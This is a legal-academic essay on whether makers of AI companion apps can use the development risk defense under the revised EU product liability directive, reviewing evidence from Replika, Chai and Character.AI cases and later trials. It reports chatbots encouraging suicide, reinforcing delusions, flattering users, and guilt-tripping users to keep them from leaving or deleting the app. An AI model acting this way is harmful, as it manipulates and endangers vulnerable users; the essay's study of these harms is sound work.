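In 2016 Adam Miner and colleagues tested four phone assistants, including Apple's Siri, with statements about suicide, depression and abuse. They reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the replies were inconsistent and incomplete. In October 2020 the French health company Nabla tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a medical assistant. When a fictitious patient asked whether to kill themselves, the model answered that they should. Neither test involved real patients, but both were cheap and any maker could have repeated them.

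In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which sorted 21 risks into six areas. In the area covering conversation, they warned that people might overestimate a system that seemed human, rely on it unsafely and confide in it, and that it could then exploit their trust. They also cited the Nabla test. Their warnings about emotional harm were mostly speculative, since they studied no users and could not estimate how often such harm would occur. The paper matters to the defense because, from then on, any company could read for free a list of these dangers drawn up inside a leading AI laboratory.

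Evidence on delusions came later and was thinner. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to report, so this was speculation, but he identified both the people at risk and the symptom to look for. In October 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that five leading chatbots regularly told users what they seemed to want to hear, partly because the people who rate answers during training sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. The experiments measured the chatbots' answers, not their effect on users' minds.

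### The study of Replika users

The American company Luka launched Replika in 2017. Replika's app store description promised "an actual emotional connection" and a friend who "genuinely cares about you", and by 2022 it had more than 10 million users. The first studies were largely favorable. Two, published in 2020 and 2021 using data from spring 2019, found that users valued the support and identified no worrying harm to mental health. A pilot study in January 2022 raised the possibility of dependence.

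Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, examined that possibility using posts from a Replika forum on Reddit. They searched the forum for words connected with mental health, loneliness and suicide, then discarded irrelevant posts, leaving 582 posts by 500 users, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Using grounded theory, they labeled what each post described, compared the labels and gradually grouped them into broader themes. Harmful or negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts describing both.

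The central theme was emotional dependence. Users kept returning to Replika although it distressed them, partly because they thought it needed them. The app told people it felt lonely without them, and some felt guilty for neglecting it. One user said Replika cried when they told it they planned to delete it. People also shared screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Distraught posts increased after major updates. The worst disruption came in late 2020, when users reported that Luka had started charging a subscription for features that had been free. Some who could not afford it mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

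The study could not show how common any of this was. The search terms favored people who were already struggling, and people with a complaint may be more likely to post. Most users appeared only once, so the researchers could not follow anyone over time. Lonely users generally said they had turned to Replika because they were lonely, not that it had made them lonely. A maker could fairly say the study did not prove that the app caused illness.

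That would not establish the defense, because the study needed only public posts and a keyword search. Luka could have run the same search at any time, and it also had the conversations themselves. The study came out in December 2022, but users had complained about the subscription change on the forum two years earlier. Dependence and distress after updates therefore probably became discoverable closer to 2020 than to 2022.

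### Italy's order and the loss of erotic role-play

On 2 February 2023, about six weeks after the study appeared, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relied on press reports of tests that had revealed risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority confirmed that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and that it did not block people who said they were under age. It also reasoned that features meant to improve a user's mood could increase the risk to vulnerable people.

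Luka blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, suspended its order on condition that Luka introduce age checks, a clearer privacy policy and a way to report inappropriate replies. In April 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros. According to the Garante's May press release, *AI* (2025), Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing the data in February 2023, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way to verify age. The Garante found that the newer age checks were still deficient and opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

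Luka's appeal, which was pending when the authority announced the fine, could succeed. In March 2026 a court in Rome ruled against the authority over a different decision about OpenAI, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The authority has continued to pursue companion makers. According to Radiocor's *AI*, a July 2026 news agency report, the authority fined the company behind Character.AI 158,000 euros, partly over its protection of minors.

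All these decisions rest on data protection law. The authority did not examine any users or find that Replika had made anyone ill, so the 2023 order is an official warning about mental health, not evidence of harm. But the order was addressed to Luka by name and published in English, and after receiving it the company could hardly say that it had no reason to investigate.

Also in early February 2023, users found that their Replikas no longer responded to erotic role-play. Many wrote that their partner had become cold or had died, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for existing users. In a letter of 31 March, summarized in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), it told the authority that sexual conversation remained available only to people who were already active on 1 February. Researchers at Harvard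 Business School found in a December 2024 working paper on the episode that many users felt their companion's identity had been lost, and mourned it.

The episode is better evidence of foreseeability than of clinical harm. The 2020 posts had already shown how users reacted to sudden changes, so by 2023 Luka could have expected distress and prepared people before removing sexual content from its app. Forum posts cannot establish how many people became clinically ill, and a company may have good reasons to remove such content from an app that children can reach.

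### Deaths and other cases

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two, had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations on the app Chai. The character he talked to was called Eliza. According to Krook, it ran on the open-source model GPT-J and encouraged him to kill himself and join it in heaven. His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. Chai's founders said they had added a message directing users in crisis to help, but journalists who tested the app afterwards still got harmful replies.

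This is a case report based on the widow's account and the messages he left. He had become severely anxious about climate change before he turned to the chatbot, and a newspaper cannot determine what would have happened without it. But the messages show a chatbot encouraging suicide in a real conversation with a vulnerable person. Until then, such encouragement had been documented mainly in screenshots and tests.

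In the same month, Chai's researchers published a paper on making their chatbots more engaging. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, their method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and increased retention by more than 30%. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce had also explicitly optimized for engagement. The Chai paper reported nothing about users' well-being, but it showed that a small company could run large experiments on its own users. This weakens any claim that Chai had no means of studying its app's effects.

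Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion, which encouraged him and assured him that he was not mad. A judge sentenced him to nine years in October 2023. Chail was psychotic when he broke in, and the messages are evidence that the chatbot reinforced his delusions but not that it created them.

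### What the companies said

In June 2022 Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of Replika's maker, Luka, told Reuters that the company heard almost every day from users who believed their companion was sentient. Her admission means that Luka knew how seriously some people took the app, though it concerned users' beliefs and not illness.

In August 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Google's safety experts had told executives in a December 2022 presentation that people who took life advice from AI could suffer "diminished health and well-being" and that some might become too dependent on it. Until the article appeared, Google could read the presentation but its rivals could not, which raises the problem of the unpublished laboratory report that Burton discussed in the hepatitis C case.

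OpenAI's public statements were less consistent. In March 2023 it disclosed that testers had induced an early version of GPT-4 to give advice or encouragement for self-harm, and said it had since reduced such replies. That September its head of safety posted about an emotional conversation with ChatGPT's new voice mode. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes her post as saying "Never tried therapy before but this is probably it?" She recommended the feature to people who used ChatGPT only for work. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing afterwards that emotional use was unexpected.

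In August 2024 OpenAI published the system card, or safety report, for GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations. A section on emotional reliance reported that some people in early testing had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI described these cases as apparently benign but said they needed study over longer periods. It added that such relationships might help lonely people but also reduce their need for human contact. The card reported a few testers' remarks and did not measure harm, but in it a leading company clearly acknowledged a risk that it had not yet studied properly. Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* had discussed emotional dependence at greater length that April. By then a 14-year-old in Florida had died after months of conversations on Character.AI, although the public learned of the case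 only in October 2024, when his mother filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Krook argues that earlier troubled launches had made the problems of chatbots "readily foreseeable", but some of his examples only weakly support a claim about mental health. Microsoft's Tay, withdrawn within a day in 2016 after producing Nazi propaganda, showed that a chatbot could offend people, and Google's Bard showed that one could get facts wrong. The Replika posts and the Belgian case are much closer to the harms at issue.

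### Evidence that companions helped

In the most important favorable study of the period, published in January 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, most of them lonely by a standard measure. Thirty students (3%) said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. About three times as many students said it had encouraged their relationships with other people as said it had displaced those relationships.

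The survey could not show that Replika prevented any deaths, because it had no comparison group and relied on the students' own explanations of why they felt better. It also included only people who had used the app for more than a month, so it missed those who quit early because the app upset them. The Reddit study had roughly the opposite bias, and neither study can show whether Replika helped more people than it harmed.

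Experiments provided better evidence, but on narrower questions. In a 2017 trial with 70 students, those who used Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, for two weeks had fewer symptoms of depression than those who received an electronic book. Woebot was not designed for friendship or romance, so the trial is weak evidence about companions. In 2024 a Harvard Business School team reported that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the benefit recurred over a week of daily use, though a week is too short to reveal the dependence that Replika users described.

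These benefits do not help a maker prove that the harms were undiscoverable, because the same app can comfort one user and endanger another. They are more relevant to whether the app is defective, since a court may ask whether a safer design would still have helped people. Laestadius and colleagues thought that Luka could improve the language model to stop it encouraging suicide. They were less sure that Luka could address dependence, because chatbots that seemed less human did not appear to bring the same benefits or harms.

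## How the revised European directive treats software, 2018 to 2026

While users, researchers and journalists were recording these harms, the European Union was revising the 1985 directive. The revision brought software and psychological injury clearly within strict liability. It kept the development risk defense but changed the date used to assess scientific and technical knowledge, in wording that can be interpreted in more than one way.

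### The experts' advice and the Commission's proposal

In May 2018 the European Commission published an evaluation that found the 1985 rules broadly adequate, but unclear for digital products and hard on people who had to prove a defect in a technically complex product. About 60% of claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded, according to the evaluation's figures as given in the European Parliament's negotiating text (2023). A later Commission assessment found that 53% of rejected claims failed on proof of the defect or its link to the damage. Neither figure separates out cases involving the development risk defense, and both leave out people who never sued.

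The Commission also asked a group of legal experts how liability should apply to new technologies. In November 2019 the group recommended that a producer be strictly liable for defects in digital products that appear after launch, as long as it still controls the updates. It added that "a development risk defence should not apply." The experts reasoned that a producer should not be able to argue that a defect was unforeseeable when it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. On this view, a company that releases a chatbot knowing that its behavior may shift unpredictably accepts that risk.

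This reasoning could also abolish the defense for medicines, because every drug company knows that a new medicine may have effects nobody has foreseen. Continuing control is a better reason to treat software differently, since a software company can replace a model overnight, while a drug company cannot change a tablet that a patient has already swallowed.

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a new directive. As the experts had recommended, it covered software and made producers liable for defects that arise through updates. But it kept the development risk defense in order to apportion risk fairly, the reason also given in the 1985 preamble. The Commission wanted the same rules everywhere, so the proposal dropped member states' option to remove the defense. Finland and Luxembourg, which had denied the defense to all producers for more than 30 years, would have had to introduce it.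 This would have reduced protection in those two countries, although the reform was meant to improve it.

### How the governments restored the derogation

The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate, agreed its position on 14 June 2023. It added an article that let a state keep an existing law denying the defense. A state could also pass a new one, but only for specific categories of products and only if the public interest justified it. The Council explained that some states might think the defense limited people's protection too much.

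Parliament's text of October 2023 contained no such article. Parliament wanted to change the date at which the state of knowledge is judged, so that a maker would have to show that the defect was undiscoverable when it launched the product or supplied its last update. It also wanted to exempt the smallest software companies if another business was liable for the same damage. In complex cases, it wanted courts to presume a defect if the claimant showed that one was possible, whereas the Council insisted that the claimant show one was likely.

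The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the compromise that negotiators reached on 14 December 2023. It includes the governments' article on derogation and their stricter test for presumptions. It omits Parliament's wording about the last update and keeps the Commission's original wording on dates. Parliament approved the directive in March 2024, and it entered into force on 8 December 2024.

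### Software is a product, but information is not

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. The details are in the recitals of the signed text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain the articles but cannot override them. Recital 13 covers software whether it runs on the user's phone or on the company's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A free app is also covered if the company supplies it in the course of business.

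The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Chai, whose app ran on the open-source model GPT-J, would have been liable for defects in the model had the directive applied in 2023. If the model comes from a commercial supplier, an injured user can claim the whole loss from either the supplier or the app maker. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. It might be able to prove this if the app maker had instructed the model to discourage users from leaving.

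Recital 13 also states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. The European Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in June 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. A column mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a painful reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

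The better view is that a user harmed by a chatbot's replies is complaining about the software that generated them. A companion maker can argue that the replies are only information, so a harmful one is no more a defective product than a harmful sentence in a novel. But an e-book contains the same text for every reader, while a companion generates each reply for one person, using training, instructions and a memory that the company designed. Recital 13 also gives software's capacity to cause damage "through its execution" as a reason for covering it, and a chatbot's execution consists largely of generating replies.

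This answer works best for patterns of behavior, such as steady flattery or repeated pleas not to log off. It is weaker for a single piece of wrong advice, which looks much more like the horseradish column. The European Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how to distinguish the two.

### Which psychological injuries count

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Recital 21 is narrower, referring to damage that is also medically certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Under the recital, courts should take into account the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases.

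Suicide, diagnosed depression and diagnosed psychotic episodes clearly fall within Article 6. Dependence is harder to fit because the classification recognizes gambling and gaming disorders but has no specific diagnosis for reliance on a chatbot. A dependent user would probably need to show another illness, such as depression or an anxiety disorder. Grief over an altered companion raises a similar problem because the classification defines prolonged grief disorder by the death of someone close.

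If a user has a recognized injury, the maker must pay for all the resulting material losses, such as therapy and lost earnings. National law decides whether it must also pay for pain and suffering. Financial loss alone is not covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent that acts on a customer's behalf under its own brand is liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Similarly, a user who spent their savings on a companion could not recover the money under the directive without also showing an injury.

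### Products that learn

When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after launch. According to recital 32, people can legitimately expect makers to design software that prevents hazardous behavior, so a maker that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

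Recital 32 is close to the experts' reasoning in 2019, but it explains the article on defects, not the article on defenses. A maker can accept that unexpected behavior made its product defective and still try to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, although the recital seems to leave little room to say that nobody could have predicted what the chatbot would do. The recital helps a claimant mainly by supporting the broader description of the defect, as a capacity to drift into harmful behavior rather than as one particular conversation.

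In deciding whether a companion app is defective, courts must also consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes predictable misuse by children, and the specific needs of its intended users. An app for lonely people may therefore have to be safer than one for the general public. Listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe, so a warning in the terms of service that companions may cause dependence would not be enough.

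### Access to evidence

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can require the company to disclose relevant evidence. For a companion maker, this could include the user's conversations, internal safety tests and complaints from other users. According to recital 42, the company may also have to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it has, such as a count of conversations in which its filters detected suicidal language.

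Disclosure under Article 9 must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets and consider the interests of third parties, such as other users whose conversations the company holds. The company can also demand evidence from the claimant, which might include medical records the claimant would prefer to keep private. Article 9 does not give researchers or journalists any access, and the directive leaves to national law whether someone outside the lawsuit, such as a model supplier, must disclose evidence.

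The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose what it must, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Most importantly for AI, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that it is likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system works inside.

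The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It could, for instance, produce evidence that a user's illness began before the first conversation.

A claimant can use a chatbot's complexity to obtain a presumption that it was defective, and the company can then argue that the same complexity kept the defect hidden. None of the presumptions concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, but the claimant doesn't need one, because the company has to prove that no one could in order to use the defense. A company that withholds its internal research will also struggle to convince a judge that no research had revealed the danger.

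### What Article 11 removes and what it leaves

Under Article 11(1)(c), a company is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at launch. Article 11(2) withdraws this exemption when the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. If a company launches a companion in 2027 and in March 2028 installs a new model that agrees with users' delusions, it cannot escape liability by showing that the 2027 version was safe.

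Article 11(2) refers only to point (c), so the development risk defense in point (e) remains available for software. The same company could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the new model's tendency to agree with delusions. The lawmakers accepted the experts' advice that producers should be liable for defects that appear after launch, but not their advice on development risks.

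The Commission's proposal offered the defense only to manufacturers. Article 11 of the final text offers it to every business that the directive makes liable, including the importer or European representative of an American company. Recital 52 confirms the European Court of Justice's 1997 standard of the most advanced accessible knowledge. Izquierdo Grau, in *development risks defence in the digital age*, observes that this recital, number 39 in the Commission's draft, adds requirements for assessing the defense. Article 11 refers only to the "objective" state of knowledge.

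### When knowledge counts

Under the 1985 directive, the development risk defense depended only on knowledge at the time of supply. Article 11(1)(e) of the revised directive refers to knowledge at launch or while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates, so a companion that runs on the company's servers normally remains under its control until the service closes.

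The outcome in the following example depends on the word "or". Suppose a company launches a companion app in January 2027 and last updates it in May 2028. In June 2028, researchers publish the first evidence of a danger that nobody could have discovered earlier. One user fell ill in March 2028, and another falls ill in October. The company could update the app throughout this period.

| When knowledge counts | User who fell ill in March 2028 | User who fell ill in October 2028 |
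|---|---|---|
| At launch only | Defense succeeds | Defense succeeds |
| At the last update (Parliament's rejected wording) | Defense succeeds | Defense succeeds |
| Throughout the period of control, up to the injury | Defense succeeds | Defense fails |
| Throughout the period of control, including after the injury | Defense fails | Defense fails |

A company would argue for the first row. In ordinary language, someone who must prove one thing "or" another may choose which to prove. Recital 59 and Article 18 both use the same "or" to describe the defense, so the wording is unlikely to be a mistake. The company could add that, under recital 51, the directive does not require anyone to provide updates, and that a fixed date makes the risk easier to insure.

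There are two good objections to letting companies choose whether the defense depends on what could be discovered at launch or while they controlled the product. First, knowledge of a danger rarely shrinks, so a company that could prove a defect was undiscoverable in 2028 could almost always prove the same for 2027. Companies would therefore always choose the launch, and the words about control would have no effect. Second, if a company introduced a defect in a 2028 update, it could say that nobody could have discovered the defect at the 2027 launch, because it did not yet exist. The defense would then excuse many of the defects for which Article 11(2) is meant to keep makers liable.

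Recital 52, which explains the exemption itself, supports these objections because it mentions only knowledge during the period of control, not at launch. Recital 59 repeats the "or", but it explains why states may depart from the defense, so it is weaker evidence of how the defense works. The European Court of Justice also reads exemptions strictly, as it did in *Veedfald*. On the most natural reading, the relevant time is launch for products that then leave the maker's control, such as a chair, and the whole period of control for products that do not.

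The negotiations support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Parliament had proposed the last update as a fixed date, and the negotiators rejected it. Under Parliament's rule, a company that learned of a danger could have preserved its defense by never updating the app again. However, the negotiators could have removed all doubt by replacing "or" with "and", and they did not.

The last row of the table is hard to exclude because the period of control, read literally, includes the years after the injury. A user who fell ill in 2028 could then rely on a discovery made in 2035, if the app was still running. That would come close to the New Jersey asbestos rule in *Beshada* and almost abolish the defense for any successful companion. A court would probably consider only knowledge available by the time of the injury, since the company could not have used later knowledge to prevent it, but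 the text does not state this limit.

Article 11 contains no grace period after a defect becomes discoverable. If researchers publish a finding that reveals a defect and the company needs three months to retrain its model, it has no development risk defense against claims by users injured during those months. This is consistent with strict liability, which does not depend on whether the company acted as fast as it reasonably could.

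### Old apps and new rules

As first published, the revised directive applied to products launched after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to cover only products launched before that date. Neither covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction of 7 May 2026 fixed this by applying the revised directive to products launched after 8 December.

The cutoff date is usually easy to apply to a chair, which reaches the market once, but harder to apply to a companion app. The directive defines placing on the market as the first supply of a product in the Union. Under that definition, someone who signs up in 2027 for an app launched in 2023 might be receiving a new product or one already on the market. The company would prefer the second reading because the 1985 directive would then apply, along with its older version of the defense and the unsettled question of whether software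 is a product at all.

Large updates weaken that argument. Under recitals 39 and 40, a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the modification, even if the change came from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

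Giving a simple chatbot a permanent memory and a romantic personality in 2027 could well meet both conditions. A company might answer that it had anticipated such features in its original risk assessment. But an assessment that discusses the risks of romantic attachment would also be strong evidence that the danger was discoverable, so the company may have to choose between arguing that it anticipated the features and arguing that the danger could not have been discovered.

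Smaller updates do not make the product new or restart the ten-year period after which an injured person loses the right to compensation. That period is 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. If a company launched a companion in 2027 and made only minor updates, the right to compensation for most injuries could therefore end in 2037, even if the company still ran the companion and controlled every reply.

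### Derogation and national law

Article 18 gives member states two ways to deny the defense. A state that already does so may keep its law if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Any state may also introduce or amend such a law for specific categories of products. The new or amended law must serve a public interest, such as public health, and go no further than necessary. The state must send the Commission the text with a justification and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

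Under the 1985 directive, a state could exclude the defense for all products. Under the revised directive, it can keep an existing general exclusion but cannot create a new one. If Finland or Luxembourg missed the deadline for keeping its general exclusion, Article 18 would let it restore the exclusion only one product category at a time. The partial exclusions in Spain, France and Hungary do not cover apps, so a user of an AI companion in those countries would face the defense unless the government adopted a new exclusion.

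Governments must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Progress was uneven in the last days before the deadline. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Germany can keep its separate act for medicines, which excludes the development risk defense, but that act does not cover apps.

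Austria was late in implementing the revised directive. Consultation on its draft law ended on 12 November, and the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria kept the development risk defense under the old directive. Its existing act defines a product as a physical thing, which is a serious obstacle for someone injured by an app. A user cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian judges must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to interpret "physical thing" to include software. The user might then have to seek compensation from the Austrian state for its delay.

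### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On the day it proposed the new product rules, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The directive would have helped people injured by AI systems obtain evidence and prove the link between a company's fault and the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

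The withdrawal makes little difference for true development risks. If nobody could have discovered a danger, a company was usually not careless in failing to prevent it, so easier rules on proving fault would rarely have helped. The loss is greater for people whom the revised directive does not cover, including users of older apps that remain under the 1985 rules and people whose distress does not amount to a recognized illness. They can still sue for negligence, but how much evidence they can obtain depends on national law, which varies between member states.

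The debate has since reopened. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring the AI liability rules back. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. The comparison is fair for careless design, but it does not settle how to treat development risks, because people have long known that chargers can overheat.

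## Studies of companion harms and benefits in 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, the evidence that chatbots could damage mental health came mostly from forum posts, press reports and companies' warnings. Since then, researchers have run randomized trials lasting up to four weeks, tested thousands of chatbot replies and surveyed the same Character.AI users about a year apart. OpenAI has also published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. This work is more rigorous, but it mostly measures loneliness, attachment and the wording of replies, and it rarely measures illness.

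Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the user's situation with two alternatives, one without the AI companion and one in which the companion has a more responsible design. Researchers can test a design by randomly giving people different versions of a chatbot, and evidence about design matters most for a product liability claim. To learn whether people would be better off with no chatbot, researchers need a group that does without one.

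### Loneliness and contact with other people

In March 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reported their joint trial of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

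Participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. With the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage faded with longer daily use. Those who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics, which does not fit the simple idea that intimate conversation causes dependence.

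The most concern was about the finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk more. The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use, because participants averaged just over five minutes a day, the heaviest user averaged 28, and about 70% had never used a companion app.

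*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a Harvard study that lasted a week, is still the main experimental evidence of benefit. Two longer trials found no lasting effect. In one, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

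In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

These findings are compatible with the Harvard results. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the Canadian trial, told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot. The relief may not last. Another researcher, Folk, compared chatbots to "social junk food" in the same article. He also said that chatbot use and loneliness each seem to predict the other, but would not call this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be causing both.

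Starting in September 2024, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and they reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively, sought companionship from them or confided in them at the start tended to be doing so a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The effect was small, with initial use one standard deviation above average predicting later well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Less in-person time with other people accounted for most of the link between continued use and lower well-being.

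Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mainly because many had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users were less likely to return, and the researchers' statistical correction cannot fully replace the missing answers. They measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so the data cannot show whether chatbot use reduced time with friends or whether people who were losing touch with friends turned to chatbots.

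A trial of sycophancy gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In the main study, 1,364 Americans, chosen to match the census, either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to agree with users, another to stay neutral and a third to challenge them.

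People given the agreeable version of the chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given the neutral version. They did not spend less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which explained about 40% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated. The 0.19-point difference falls far short of an illness, but the chatbot's agreeableness probably caused it, since participants were randomly assigned.

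### Emotional dependence

The strongest evidence that design affects attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They changed the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model while it ran, making it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, at five levels. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, described feelings and claimed to have had personal experiences.

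They had 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, use these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers regard wanting something more while liking it less as a possible sign of dependence, and 23% of participants showed this pattern. Warmth raised the risk by about 4 percentage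 points, or one additional person in every 23. When people also talked about personal matters, as users of a companion app usually do, warmth affected one additional person in every 11.

The estimate of one in 11 is clearly statistically significant, but the estimate of one in 23 only barely is. Both are based on a pattern in questionnaire scores, so neither is a count of people with a disorder. Warmth made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, possibly because only the political conversations helped.

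Users became most attached to a moderately warm model and less attached to a gushing one. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth and found that companies were making them steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was already close to the level that produced the most attachment. A maker that relies on users' first impressions will tend to choose this level of warmth, because it appeals to users immediately, while attachment takes weeks to develop.

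The 21-day trial gives some reason for caution about calling AI companions "addictive". A follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

All these trials recruited adults or university students, and evidence on younger users is much weaker. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes a study of 318 Reddit posts by Character.AI users who said they were between 13 and 17. Many described starting for fun or comfort, then using it obsessively, losing sleep and getting lower grades. As with the earlier Replika posts, nobody can tell how typical these teenagers were.

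### Replies that discourage users from leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, August 2025) examined how companion apps respond when someone says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play a user who chatted briefly and then said they were leaving, and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps.

On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies tried to keep the user from leaving. Some made users feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some role-played grabbing them by the arm. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used these tactics. This suggests that a companion can be designed without them, which could help a claimant who has to show that a safer design was possible.

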